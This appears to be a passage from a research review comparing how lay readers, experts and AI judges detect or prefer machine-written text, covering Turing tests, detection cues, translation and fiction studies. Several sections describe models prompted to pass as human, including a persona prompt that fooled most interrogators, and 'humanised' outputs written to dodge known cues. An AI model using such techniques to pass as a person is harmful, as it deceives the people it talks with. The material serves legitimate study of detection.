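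The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Under sentence structure, they cited formulas such as "not only … but also" and lists that always had three items. Grammar, originality and the style of quotations each came up in a fifth to a quarter of explanations. One reader said that every expert in a machine-written article talks the same way. Another cue was that human journalists keep writing "says", while models tend to write "notes" or "explains".

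The five experienced judges noticed different things. Only Judge 1 commented on the names of invented people, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Judge 4 concentrated on how an article flowed, and Judge 5 on whether its quotations sounded natural. Their majority vote could therefore be right even when one judge's preferred cue failed.

Mistaken beliefs were also common in the Czech experiment, published in a journal as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). Readers found GPT-4o's passage easier to read than the human one in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable passage. They also expected AI to sound formal and prepared, like an administrative document. Among readers who received no feedback, those who agreed more strongly that AI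 writes grammatically did better, with the odds of a right answer about four times as high at the top of the seven-point agreement scale as at the bottom. This fits the difference over grammar in the table above, but it was one of only two significant results in 18 tests, which covered nine questions about attitudes in each of two groups.

Lists like these record what people say they noticed, which may differ from what swayed them. Zhao and colleagues compared the two and found that, with GPT-4, the features people mentioned matched fairly well with the ones that predicted their choices. When people had to find GPT-5's answer, the match was no better than when the features were randomly shuffled. The experienced readers' accuracy shows that they noticed something real, but it doesn't confirm every item on their list.

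Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between the cues readers said they used and their accuracy in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*. Their 390 Japanese readers judged eight public comments on government business, one by a person and seven by AI systems, and then described what they had looked for. The researchers used a computer to sort these descriptions into four groups. Accuracy was 41% for readers who gave no real reason, 43% for those who cited wording and sentence endings, 44% for those who cited logical connections and formality, and 45% for those who cited overall structure and originality.

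In the researchers' statistical model, attention to the whole text was associated with better results than attention to wording. But someone answering at random would have been right 43% of the time, because three of the seven points on the answer scale counted as right. The groups also changed when the researchers sorted the descriptions with a different language model. This is weak evidence that any of the four approaches worked. How often people used language models had no clear effect either.

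### Learning from feedback

The Czech experiment offers the most direct evidence that people can learn to recognise machine-written text. Milička and colleagues showed readers pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and randomly assigned the readers to two groups. One group learned which passage was which after each pair, and the other saw its results only at the end. Neither group received advice on what to look for.

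The readers with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. On pairs, those scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19. The odds of a right answer more than doubled over the 17 pairs for readers with feedback, so their 65.1% average probably understates how good they were by the end. Even so, they remained far below the experienced readers in Russell's study, who had a d′ of about 3.2, though on much longer texts.

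Much of the benefit of feedback seems to have come from readers unlearning false rules. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when a reader found the human passage more readable as when they found GPT-4o's more readable. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4. Some readers without feedback, but none with it, were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they stuck to a false rule.

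Feedback did not change average confidence, which was a little over 4 out of 7 in both groups, but it did change how confidence related to accuracy. Readers without feedback were less accurate when they were more confident, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the top confidence rating. Highly confident readers with feedback did much better, although the overall link between confidence and accuracy in their group was not statistically significant (p = .086). Giving more weight to confident verdicts could therefore make an evaluation's result worse if its judges have never received feedback.

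This was all in one session with one model, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts. Feedback also doesn't always help. Milička and colleagues point out that Jakesch and colleagues gave immediate feedback on self-descriptions and saw no improvement.

Loth and colleagues report that accuracy on their news website rose over a visitor's first 15 to 20 judgments and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". They attribute this to learning followed by fatigue. But the study's counts are inconsistent, so it is unclear how many people got that far. With so few human-written items, a growing tendency to answer "machine" would also look like learning.

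### Five minutes of training on faces

Experiments with faces show more clearly what short training changes. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In about five minutes of training, participants looked at six synthetic faces with visible flaws, such as badly drawn hair or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces with feedback.

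| Group | d′ untrained | d′ trained | c untrained | c trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Without training, ordinary people did worse than chance because the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Training raised sensitivity in both ordinary people and super-recognisers, but ordinary people still only reached chance. It also removed the general bias towards answering "real". The gain in sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that super-recognisers don't owe their advantage to spotting flaws, since they would then have had less to learn from the training.

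In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), training mostly made people more suspicious. The 184 participants judged 16 images, had either training or a coffee break, and then judged 16 more. Trained participants' accuracy rose from 57% to 79% on synthetic faces but fell from 78% to 63% on real ones. Based on these averages, sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.94 to 1.15, while response bias (c) moved from 0.30 to −0.24. Neither measure changed for the coffee group. Reporting only the results for synthetic faces would have made the training look far more effective than it was.

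The improvement was also limited to GAN faces, where detection rose from 25% to 63%. For faces from a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, the trained group scored 95% and the coffee group 93%. People already recognised about nine in ten diffusion faces beforehand, so they had little room to improve, and the similar scores don't show that the lesson failed to carry over. Each figure after the break is based on only four images.

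### How long does a cue last?

Cues that judges learn from experience or training are useful only while new models still produce the habits or visible flaws behind them. Answer length stopped working as a cue between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers beat chance on StyleGAN2 faces in earlier research, but their own untrained super-recognisers did not on faces from its successor, StyleGAN3.

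The readers in the study by Russell and colleagues ran into the same problem within a few batches. Judge 2, who mislabelled many articles in the Claude batch, relied on vocabulary more than the others did and didn't know which words Claude overused. O1-pro's informal style misled Judge 3, who mentioned formality in 67% of explanations for o1-pro and 83% for its "humanised" version, but never when judging Claude's articles or GPT-4o's paraphrased ones.

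Vocabulary also became less useful to the group as a whole. It came up in 70% of correct explanations for GPT-4o, 57% for o1-pro and 42% for humanised o1-pro, whose instructions listed the words to avoid. The majority vote stayed almost perfect, so a group that uses varied cues can remain accurate when one of them becomes less useful. Any single cue may stop working once someone writes it into a prompt. The typing errors that marked human answers in the Strange Stories study look especially easy to imitate, and GPT-5 had not been told to include them.

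The cues of 2026 also depend on which company made the model. *Frontier models need only one text* asked AI judges to explain how they recognised each developer's writing. The judges said that GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms, Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, and Claude's stories end quietly. A reader who learned in 2024 to look for an uplifting conclusion could easily miss Claude's quiet endings. Some old cues survive. For example, Gemini still gives the invented people in its news articles common default names.

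A proper experiment would train readers on one model's output and test them months later on its successor's. Neither the Czech experiment nor the two on faces did this, so we can't tell from them how often judges would need retraining.

### AI judges as a check

An AI judge can help show whether human judges fail because of the text or because of how they read it. If any judge can reliably tell two sources apart, the text must contain information that distinguishes them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 (close to the maximum of 2.56), equivalent to roughly nine right answers in ten. GPT-5 did about as well as the classifier, on pairs where people were right 56% to 65% of the time. It was judging its own writing, which may have helped, but the classifier had no such advantage.

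More recent results for longer texts support the same conclusion. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Gemini 4 Carbon labelled one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI prose and detected 97% of fully machine-written ones. The leading models also stayed accurate on stories that appeared after their training, so they can't simply have memorised the answers. AI prose still differs from human prose, at least when nobody has tried to disguise it.

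An AI judge's failure is much weaker evidence. GPT-4 did worse than people on the Strange Stories pairs, although the classifier could tell 98.3% of them apart. Across the 61 models in the newer study, accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (r = 0.94).

AI judges also seem to have something like LLM familiarity. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for 20% of texts by models from eight other developers. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author for 2% of Reddit comments by users with no other activity in the same forum over the previous year, and for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts there. The paper's explanation is that models best identify the writers they have probably seen most in training.

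The evidence that exposure matters is good for the named individuals, because accuracy also rises with a model's self-reported familiarity with the person. For developers, another possible explanation is that smaller companies trained their models on larger companies' output, so the texts really do resemble each other. For telling human from AI text, exposure is only a plausible explanation. Models now train on a web that contains a lot of machine-written text, which made up an estimated 31% of filtered web text in August 2026. An AI judge that fails on an obscure new model may not have been trained on enough of that model's writing.

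AI judges could also teach people to detect AI text. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that gives specific evidence for each verdict, and proposes that readers could use its explanations to improve their own detection. But an accurate judge can misdescribe the cues it uses. GPT-5's explanations treated greater detail and readability as signs of AI, but its choices in the Strange Stories pairs showed the opposite pattern. A reader who learned from those explanations would learn both cues backwards, and would need feedback on real examples to discover the mistake.

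## Does the choice of interrogators decide who passes a Turing test?

Interrogators in a Turing test can ask questions, while the judges in the detection studies mostly read finished texts. In the game Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and then says which is which. The machine tries to pass as human, and the person tries to help the interrogator get it right. Researchers now call the hidden players witnesses.

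Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. He didn't say who counts as average, but in a 1952 radio discussion he said the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, quote both remarks and argue that 70% was a prediction, not a pass mark. On their reading, a machine passes if interrogators are no better at identifying it than at telling a woman from a man pretending to be one. Most recent tests instead set the pass mark at 50%, the score an interrogator would get by guessing.

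Turing tests with lay interrogators measure something different from tests with expert interrogators. A machine that fools laypeople can deceive much of the public, even if experts would recognize it as a machine. Testing whether anyone can still tell it from a person requires the best interrogators available.

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, did not settle which kind of judge to use, and accounts differ on which kind it had. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, call its judges experts, while Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, repeat the complaint that they were untrained and decided too quickly. No program won the medal for fooling half of the judges. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test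 by 2029, which requires the kind of rules that Turing left out.

### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen first put a simpler version of the game online. The interrogator talked to a single witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was human. The players were unpaid volunteers who found the site through social media. Across the 4,730 games that Jones and Bergen analysed, GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced interrogators that it was human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people.

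Interrogators who said they knew more about LLMs were right more often (z = 2.59, where anything beyond about 2 is unlikely to be chance). Most of the difference was between people who reported no knowledge and everyone else. How often people used chatbots had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose with the number of games a person had played (z = 7.43).

The knowledge result is less reliable than it looks. A machine was the witness in about 83% of the games, so a bias towards answering "machine" would by itself raise accuracy. When Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis with d′, which removes that bias, no background variable had a significant effect (all p > .1), although they describe the two analyses as similar in their main text. The d′ analysis is also weak, because nearly half the participants played only one game, and one game provides very little information about a person's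 d′.

The evidence that practice helps is stronger. Accuracy rose as participants played more games, for both human and machine witnesses. If participants had only become more inclined to answer "machine", their accuracy with human witnesses would have fallen. The site also revealed who the witness was after each game, and similar feedback helped the Czech readers in the study by Milička and colleagues. However, only 12% of participants played four or more games, and those who were already good at the game may have been more likely to keep playing.

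A controlled follow-up did not confirm the knowledge effect. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through the paid-study website Prolific. Before the study, they predicted that interrogators who knew more about LLMs would do better, but they found no difference (p = .87). Older interrogators did somewhat worse.

The title of that paper overstates its result. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games and real people human in 67%, a statistically significant gap that corresponds to a low but nonzero d′ of about 0.34. Interrogators with the same d′ who saw a person and GPT-4 side by side should pick the person about 60% of the time. Interrogators can therefore have some ability to tell the two apart even when the AI's pass rate in a two-party test is 50%. A three-party test removes that ambiguity.

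### Undergraduates and Prolific workers

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and then with 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a witness and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The machine won if the interrogator chose it.

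OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 each played with two prompts. The minimal prompt gave the model the rules and some recent news, and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. OpenAI's GPT-4o played with the minimal prompt only. The fourth system was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword-matching rules. There were 1,023 games in all.

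| System | Win rate against undergraduates | Win rate against Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| LLaMA-3.1, persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMA-3.1, minimal | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

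All six systems won more often against Prolific workers than against undergraduates. Over all games, the undergraduates correctly picked the human 61% of the time and the Prolific workers 47%. Among the persona-prompted systems, LLaMA had the largest gap in win rate between the two groups, at 19 percentage points. Each interrogator met that system at most once, so a few easily fooled people couldn't have produced the gap by voting many times. A gap that large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

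Whether two of the systems passed depended on the pool of interrogators. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. With the minimal prompt, LLaMA and GPT-4.5 both passed by that rule with Prolific workers but failed with undergraduates. With the persona, both models passed in both pools. GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses significantly in both, but LLaMA did so only among Prolific workers. ELIZA failed in both pools.

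The rule makes it easier for a system to pass if it plays few games, because in a small sample a win rate has to be further below 50% for the difference to be significant. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt passed with a 42% win rate over 76 games, but would have failed with the same rate over twice as many.

This difference also may not be due to the interrogators alone, because the human witnesses differed too. The undergraduates questioned other undergraduates, and the Prolific workers questioned other Prolific workers. The students, whose average age was 21, may come across as more obviously human in a chat than the Prolific workers, whose average age was 39. To separate the two effects, students would have to question Prolific workers, and Prolific workers would have to question students.

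Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific workers because they shared common ground with the human witnesses, who were also students. A student can ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, and another student will know the answer. The researchers put some of this knowledge in the models' prompts, including the psychology department's current courses, but a prompt can't hold everything that students share. Questioning technique seems to explain less of the difference. The undergraduates asked more about logic and maths and the Prolific workers asked more about emotions, but the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies compared.

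### Why didn't familiarity with language models help?

After the last round, participants rated their knowledge of how LLMs work and how often they used chatbots. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy in either pool. LLM familiarity also showed no effect in the 2024 test or in a later test with longer chats, making four samples in total.

Sample size is part of the explanation, since each interrogator gave only about four verdicts. If half of the interrogators were familiar with LLMs and half were not, a study of this size could reliably detect a true gap between the halves only if it were at least 12 or 13 points or so. The study could easily miss a five-point advantage, but it would detect a gap of about 40 points, like the one between the two groups of readers in Russell's study, unless very few participants had that kind of skill.

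The questions were also crude. Nothing in the exit survey asked whether people had edited machine-written prose, as Russell's best readers had.

The conversations were also short. A typical one had eight messages, about four from the witness, and none could be longer than 300 characters. That left little room for the stock vocabulary and upbeat endings that give away a machine-written article, and the persona prompt included an instruction to use slang. An interrogator familiar with ordinary ChatGPT prose might even be misled, as Russell's Judge 3 was by informal articles.

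The chats did contain usable evidence, though. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test to automatic judges. The interrogators had been right on 55% of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on 89%. The interrogators therefore failed largely because they didn't use evidence that was in the chats, which Zhao and colleagues would call a failure of readout.

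The persona prompt did the most to lower the accuracy of the human interrogators and Opus. Against systems without it, the interrogators were right 69% of the time and Opus 96%. Against systems with it, they were right 40% and 59% of the time, while GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The automatic judges had some advantages over the interrogators. Hager and colleagues note that the best of them came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' writing. The automatic judges also only had to read the conversations, whereas the interrogators had to think of questions under a time limit.

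Few interrogators asked questions that would be hard for a machine. In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk about jobs or daily activities. The strategies associated with the most accurate verdicts were rarely used. It isn't clear that those strategies improved accuracy, since skilled interrogators may be the ones who think of them.

Together, the four samples make it unlikely that self-reported familiarity gives ordinary students and online workers a large advantage in these chats. The samples provide little evidence about people with Russell-style experience.

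### What ELIZA checks

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if the test fails to find a difference between it and a human, so bored interrogators who click at random would let any machine pass. ELIZA's results are a check on this, because if everyone guessed, it would also win half its games. Its win rates of 18% and 27% were significantly below 50%, so at least some interrogators in both pools were paying attention and could spot a weak machine.

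ELIZA's win rate also gives a rough upper limit on how often interrogators guessed. If they either guess, and so choose ELIZA half the time, or always catch it, the share of guesses is twice ELIZA's win rate, or about 37% among the undergraduates and 55% among the Prolific workers. These limits allow for a lot of guessing. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so extra guessing in the Prolific pool could explain why the four weakest systems did better there. It can't explain why LLaMA with the persona went from 45% to 65%, because guessing alone can't push a system past 50%.

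The true amount of guessing was probably lower, because many people who chose ELIZA as the human had a reason. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. In the 2023 test, some interrogators thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI. These people expected a machine to be polite, helpful and fluent, and ELIZA was none of those things. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt was far more capable but won only 21% of games across both pools, compared with ELIZA's 23%.

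ELIZA's score therefore depends on what interrogators expect of AI as well as on how carefully they judge. An interrogator who had never used ChatGPT would have no reason to think a machine couldn't be rude, so a little familiarity with modern chatbots might make someone more likely to choose ELIZA as the human. This makes ELIZA less reliable both as a check on interrogators and as an anchor, an unchanged opponent used to compare pools of them.

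Expectations also help explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the human witnesses. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, and the persona prompt made GPT-4.5 seem close to their idea of a person and far from their idea of an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

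### Longer chats, bonuses and no time limit

Because five minutes split between two witnesses is short, Jones and Bergen ran another test with 15-minute games. The 205 Prolific workers exchanged nearly three times as many messages per conversation as in the five-minute test. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA won 56%. ELIZA won 17%. LLaMA had won 65% with Prolific workers in the shorter test, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but the drop could be due to chance. Interrogators' knowledge of LLMs and their chatbot use again made no significant difference.

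Rahimov and colleagues changed several conditions at once. They compared two tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk: a simple two-minute test, and a five-minute one in which interrogators saw a person and a machine side by side, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and could double a 50-cent payment by answering correctly. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small by current standards. Interrogators' accuracy rose from 44% in the simple test to 71% in the longer one when the model was prompted to act human, and from 68% to 93% when it was not.

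With only 29 to 41 people in each condition, the exact sizes of those gains are uncertain. The paper's test statistics don't match its counts, but both gains are still statistically significant after recalculation. The bigger problem is that the simple test had no human witnesses, so its 44% and 68% are true positive rates with no false positive rates to compare them with. The improvement may therefore come as much from the switch to side-by-side judging as from the bonus, the quiz or the extra time. In the simple test with the human-like prompt, people who called themselves advanced AI users did worse than intermediate ones, but 41 people split into three groups are too few to support a conclusion about experience.

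Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. They recruited from a university in New Zealand and, following Turing's remark of 1952, excluded anyone with a background in computer science or philosophy from the human-against-machine game. Only one interrogator in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person, so laypeople were right 97% of the time, a far higher rate than in any of Jones and Bergen's pools.

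Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but the choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than either of the LLMs that passed the five-minute test, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators caught GPT-4o with the minimal prompt in 79% of games despite the time limit. Against GPT-5 with a persona, interrogators given three times as long were right in only 41% of games. The New Zealand result does show that interrogators don't need expertise in AI to catch a machine that imitates a person badly enough.

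Unlike Russell and colleagues' readers, none of the interrogators in these tests were chosen for proven skill. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and even a minority of skilled interrogators could change a result. Suppose they picked the human 94% of the time, as often as Russell's five readers were right on their first batch, and the other interrogators did as before. LLaMA with the persona, which won 56% of its five-minute games across both pools, would fall to 50% if one interrogator in eight were skilled. For GPT-4.5, at 73%, it would take about one in three. But 94% is a generous assumption for a short chat with a model that has been told to use slang. GPTZero's results suggest that the conversations contain clues, yet even Opus 4.6, with no time pressure, was right on only 59% of the persona-prompted pairs.

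## Do experts and ordinary readers prefer the same outputs?

Translation researchers argued about expert and lay judges well before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English, meaning that its translations' ratings did not differ significantly from those of professional translations. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences in random order.

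Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators and asked them to choose between the human and machine versions. When the translators compared single sentences for accuracy of meaning, they chose the human version in 86 of the 189 comparisons that weren't ties. When they compared whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178, a significant preference.

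Other professionals, who saw only the English and judged which version read better, preferred the human one even in single sentences, 106 times out of 172. On accuracy of meaning, professionals showed a significant preference only when they had the whole article. Some of the machine's faults appear only across sentences. In one article the human translator gave an app the same English name throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In Zhao and colleagues' terms, judging single sentences causes a failure of encoding, since no one sentence contains the inconsistency. Läubli and colleagues had no lay raters, so their study can't show whether ordinary bilinguals would have noticed the inconsistency in a whole article.

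*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of judge. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked a human translation and machine translations from Microsoft and Google, with the neighbouring sentences in view. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the professionals and by a non-significant 0.38 points among the researchers.

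The professionals also agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is how often two judges agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The professionals had a κ of 0.254 and the others 0.130. With so few people this is thin evidence, and the values for Läubli's professionals ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, so the two kinds of judge overlap.

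### Same scale, different judges

The best evidence from translation comes from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took ten translations of each test set from a 2020 translation competition, some by people and most by machines. Crowd workers and six professional translators rated them on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the rest of the document in view. These are some of the average scores for Chinese into English:

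| Translation | Crowd workers (rank out of 10) | Professionals (rank out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) |

Crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the two human translators seventh, while professionals ranked both humans above every machine. The two groups agreed much more on English-to-German translations, but they differed over one that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machines, while professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

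Some of the crowd's odd ordering may be noise, because each passage got only one crowd rating but three professional ones. The professionals' ordering looks more reliable, because another six professionals produced the same ranking for Chinese into English, except that theirs broke one tie. This second group marked individual errors instead of giving an overall score, and counted a major error as five minor ones in most categories.

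Readers without translation training can prefer human translations too. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 people who read a lot of fiction and gave them the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in two English versions, the published human translation and one from a system built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After reading about 30 pages of each version, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons. When they later compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words, they preferred it in 522 of 772.

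Only the result for short passages was statistically significant, but the shares are similar (63% and 68%), so the main difference may be the number of verdicts. The preference also depended heavily on the book. Readers chose the machine's version in 4% of passages from one novel and 88% of those from another.

### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much larger comparison on original prose. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without being told which was which, and chose the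 better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style.

The readers were 28 people with graduate training in writing, mostly in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, and 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. Together they made 10,920 judgments. On writing quality, the MFA readers were less likely to choose the AI excerpt (odds ratio 0.13), while the general readers were more likely to choose it (odds ratio 1.82).

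The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt by the odds that they choose a human one. If they choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

A value of 1 means no preference. Because the odds are squared, the ratio looks more extreme than the readers' actual choices. The MFA readers' odds ratio of 0.13 means they chose AI about 27% of the time, and the general readers' 1.82 means they chose it about 57% of the time.

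The table gives the results for these prompted texts and for a later set by GPT-4o after fine-tuning (extra training) on one author's complete works. In each cell, the share of choices that favored the AI text is calculated from the odds ratio.

| Readers and AI texts | Quality: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Style: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Agreement on quality (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, prompted | 0.13 (27%) | 0.16 (29%) | 0.41 |
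| General, prompted | 1.82 (57%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.08 |
| MFA, fine-tuned | 1.87 (58%) | 8.16 (74%) | 0.67 |
| General, fine-tuned | 5.42 (70%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.12 |

With prompted texts, the two groups had opposite preferences on quality. The general readers also barely agreed with one another. If chance agreement is 50%, their κ of 0.08 means that two of them chose the same excerpt about 54% of the time, compared with about 70% for two MFA readers. Careless clicking could explain some of their disagreement but, as in the Turing tests, not a result above 50%.

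Besides their training, the MFA readers differed from the others in having written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they did judge work by people from similar programmes, who had probably learned to admire similar prose. Part of their preference for human writing may therefore come from tastes they shared with the writers.

### The gap depends on the system

Fine-tuning shifted the MFA readers' preference from human to AI writing and strengthened the general readers' preference for AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same pattern, using separate majority votes of three experts and five lay judges for each pair. With prompted texts, the experts preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI excerpt in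 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, a gap of 6.7 points.

Both papers describe 28 trained writers, the same 50 authors and the same models, so they appear to share their experts and aren't independent replications. They differ on whether a gap between experts and lay readers remains after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found a gap of 6.7 points, which was not significant, but with only 90 pairs the margin of error is about 14 points. The 2025 paper, with many more lay readers, found that they still favoured the AI texts significantly more than experts did. In its individual verdicts, the gap was about 31 points before fine-tuning and 12 after. The initial gap is wider in the majority votes, partly because majority voting exaggerates a group's preference.

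The two sets of texts weren't fully matched either. The prompted excerpts came from three models and imitated 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and imitated 30 living authors. These differences could explain some of the change, but hardly a shift of about 30 points among the MFA readers.

Researchers who tested only the prompted texts could have concluded that trained writers prefer human prose in general, but their results would have shown only that the writers preferred it to what the three models wrote when prompted. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap for prompted text in late 2026 is unknown.

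### Readers who weigh different things

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer an explanation for such disagreements. They describe a reader's opinion of a text as a weighted sum,

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where each x is a measurable feature of the text, such as sentence length or variety of topics, and each w is how much that reader cares about it.

Two readers can prefer different stories without either being mistaken, because they may weight the same qualities differently. In a hypothetical example, an AI story scores 8 for readability and 4 for thematic depth, and a human story scores 5 and 8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and depth 0.3 values the AI story at 6.8 and the human one at 5.9. A reader with the reverse weights values them at 5.2 and 7.1. If a better system then writes a story that scores 8 for readability and 9 for depth, both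 readers prefer it to the human story, much as both groups came to prefer the fine-tuned texts.

Marco and colleagues estimated each reader's priorities from five existing collections of story ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict, from differences in 17 features, which of two stories the reader had rated higher, and checked which features the model relied on most. The readers fell into two clusters. Sentence structure, varied vocabulary and readability mattered more in the cluster of mostly lay readers. In the other, mostly critics and professional writers, the important features included the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and the handling of emotion. Literature students were split between the two.

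The groups read different stories, which weakens this analysis. In one collection, business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers, and preferred the AI's in 58% of comparisons. In another, critics compared GPT-4's writing with the novelist Patricio Pron's, and preferred the AI's in 13%. Pron was a far stronger opponent than the average writers, so the difference between 58% and 13% can't be attributed to the readers. The clusters may have the same problem, because a feature can only predict someone's preferences if it varies among the stories they read.

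Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study avoids this problem because experts and lay judges read the same pairs. The judges' written reasons fit Marco's account fairly well. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and what a character's behaviour revealed.

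The account could also explain a well-known result about poetry. According to Marco and colleagues, Porter and Machery (2024) found that lay readers often preferred AI-generated poems even to the work of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. A reader who mainly wants a poem to be easy to follow has a reason to choose a plain modern one over a difficult old one. But none of the five collections contains poems, so this explanation extends Marco's finding beyond its data. The poetry result is also limited to lay readers, so we can't infer from it what poets or critics would have chosen.

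### Disliking a text and recognising it

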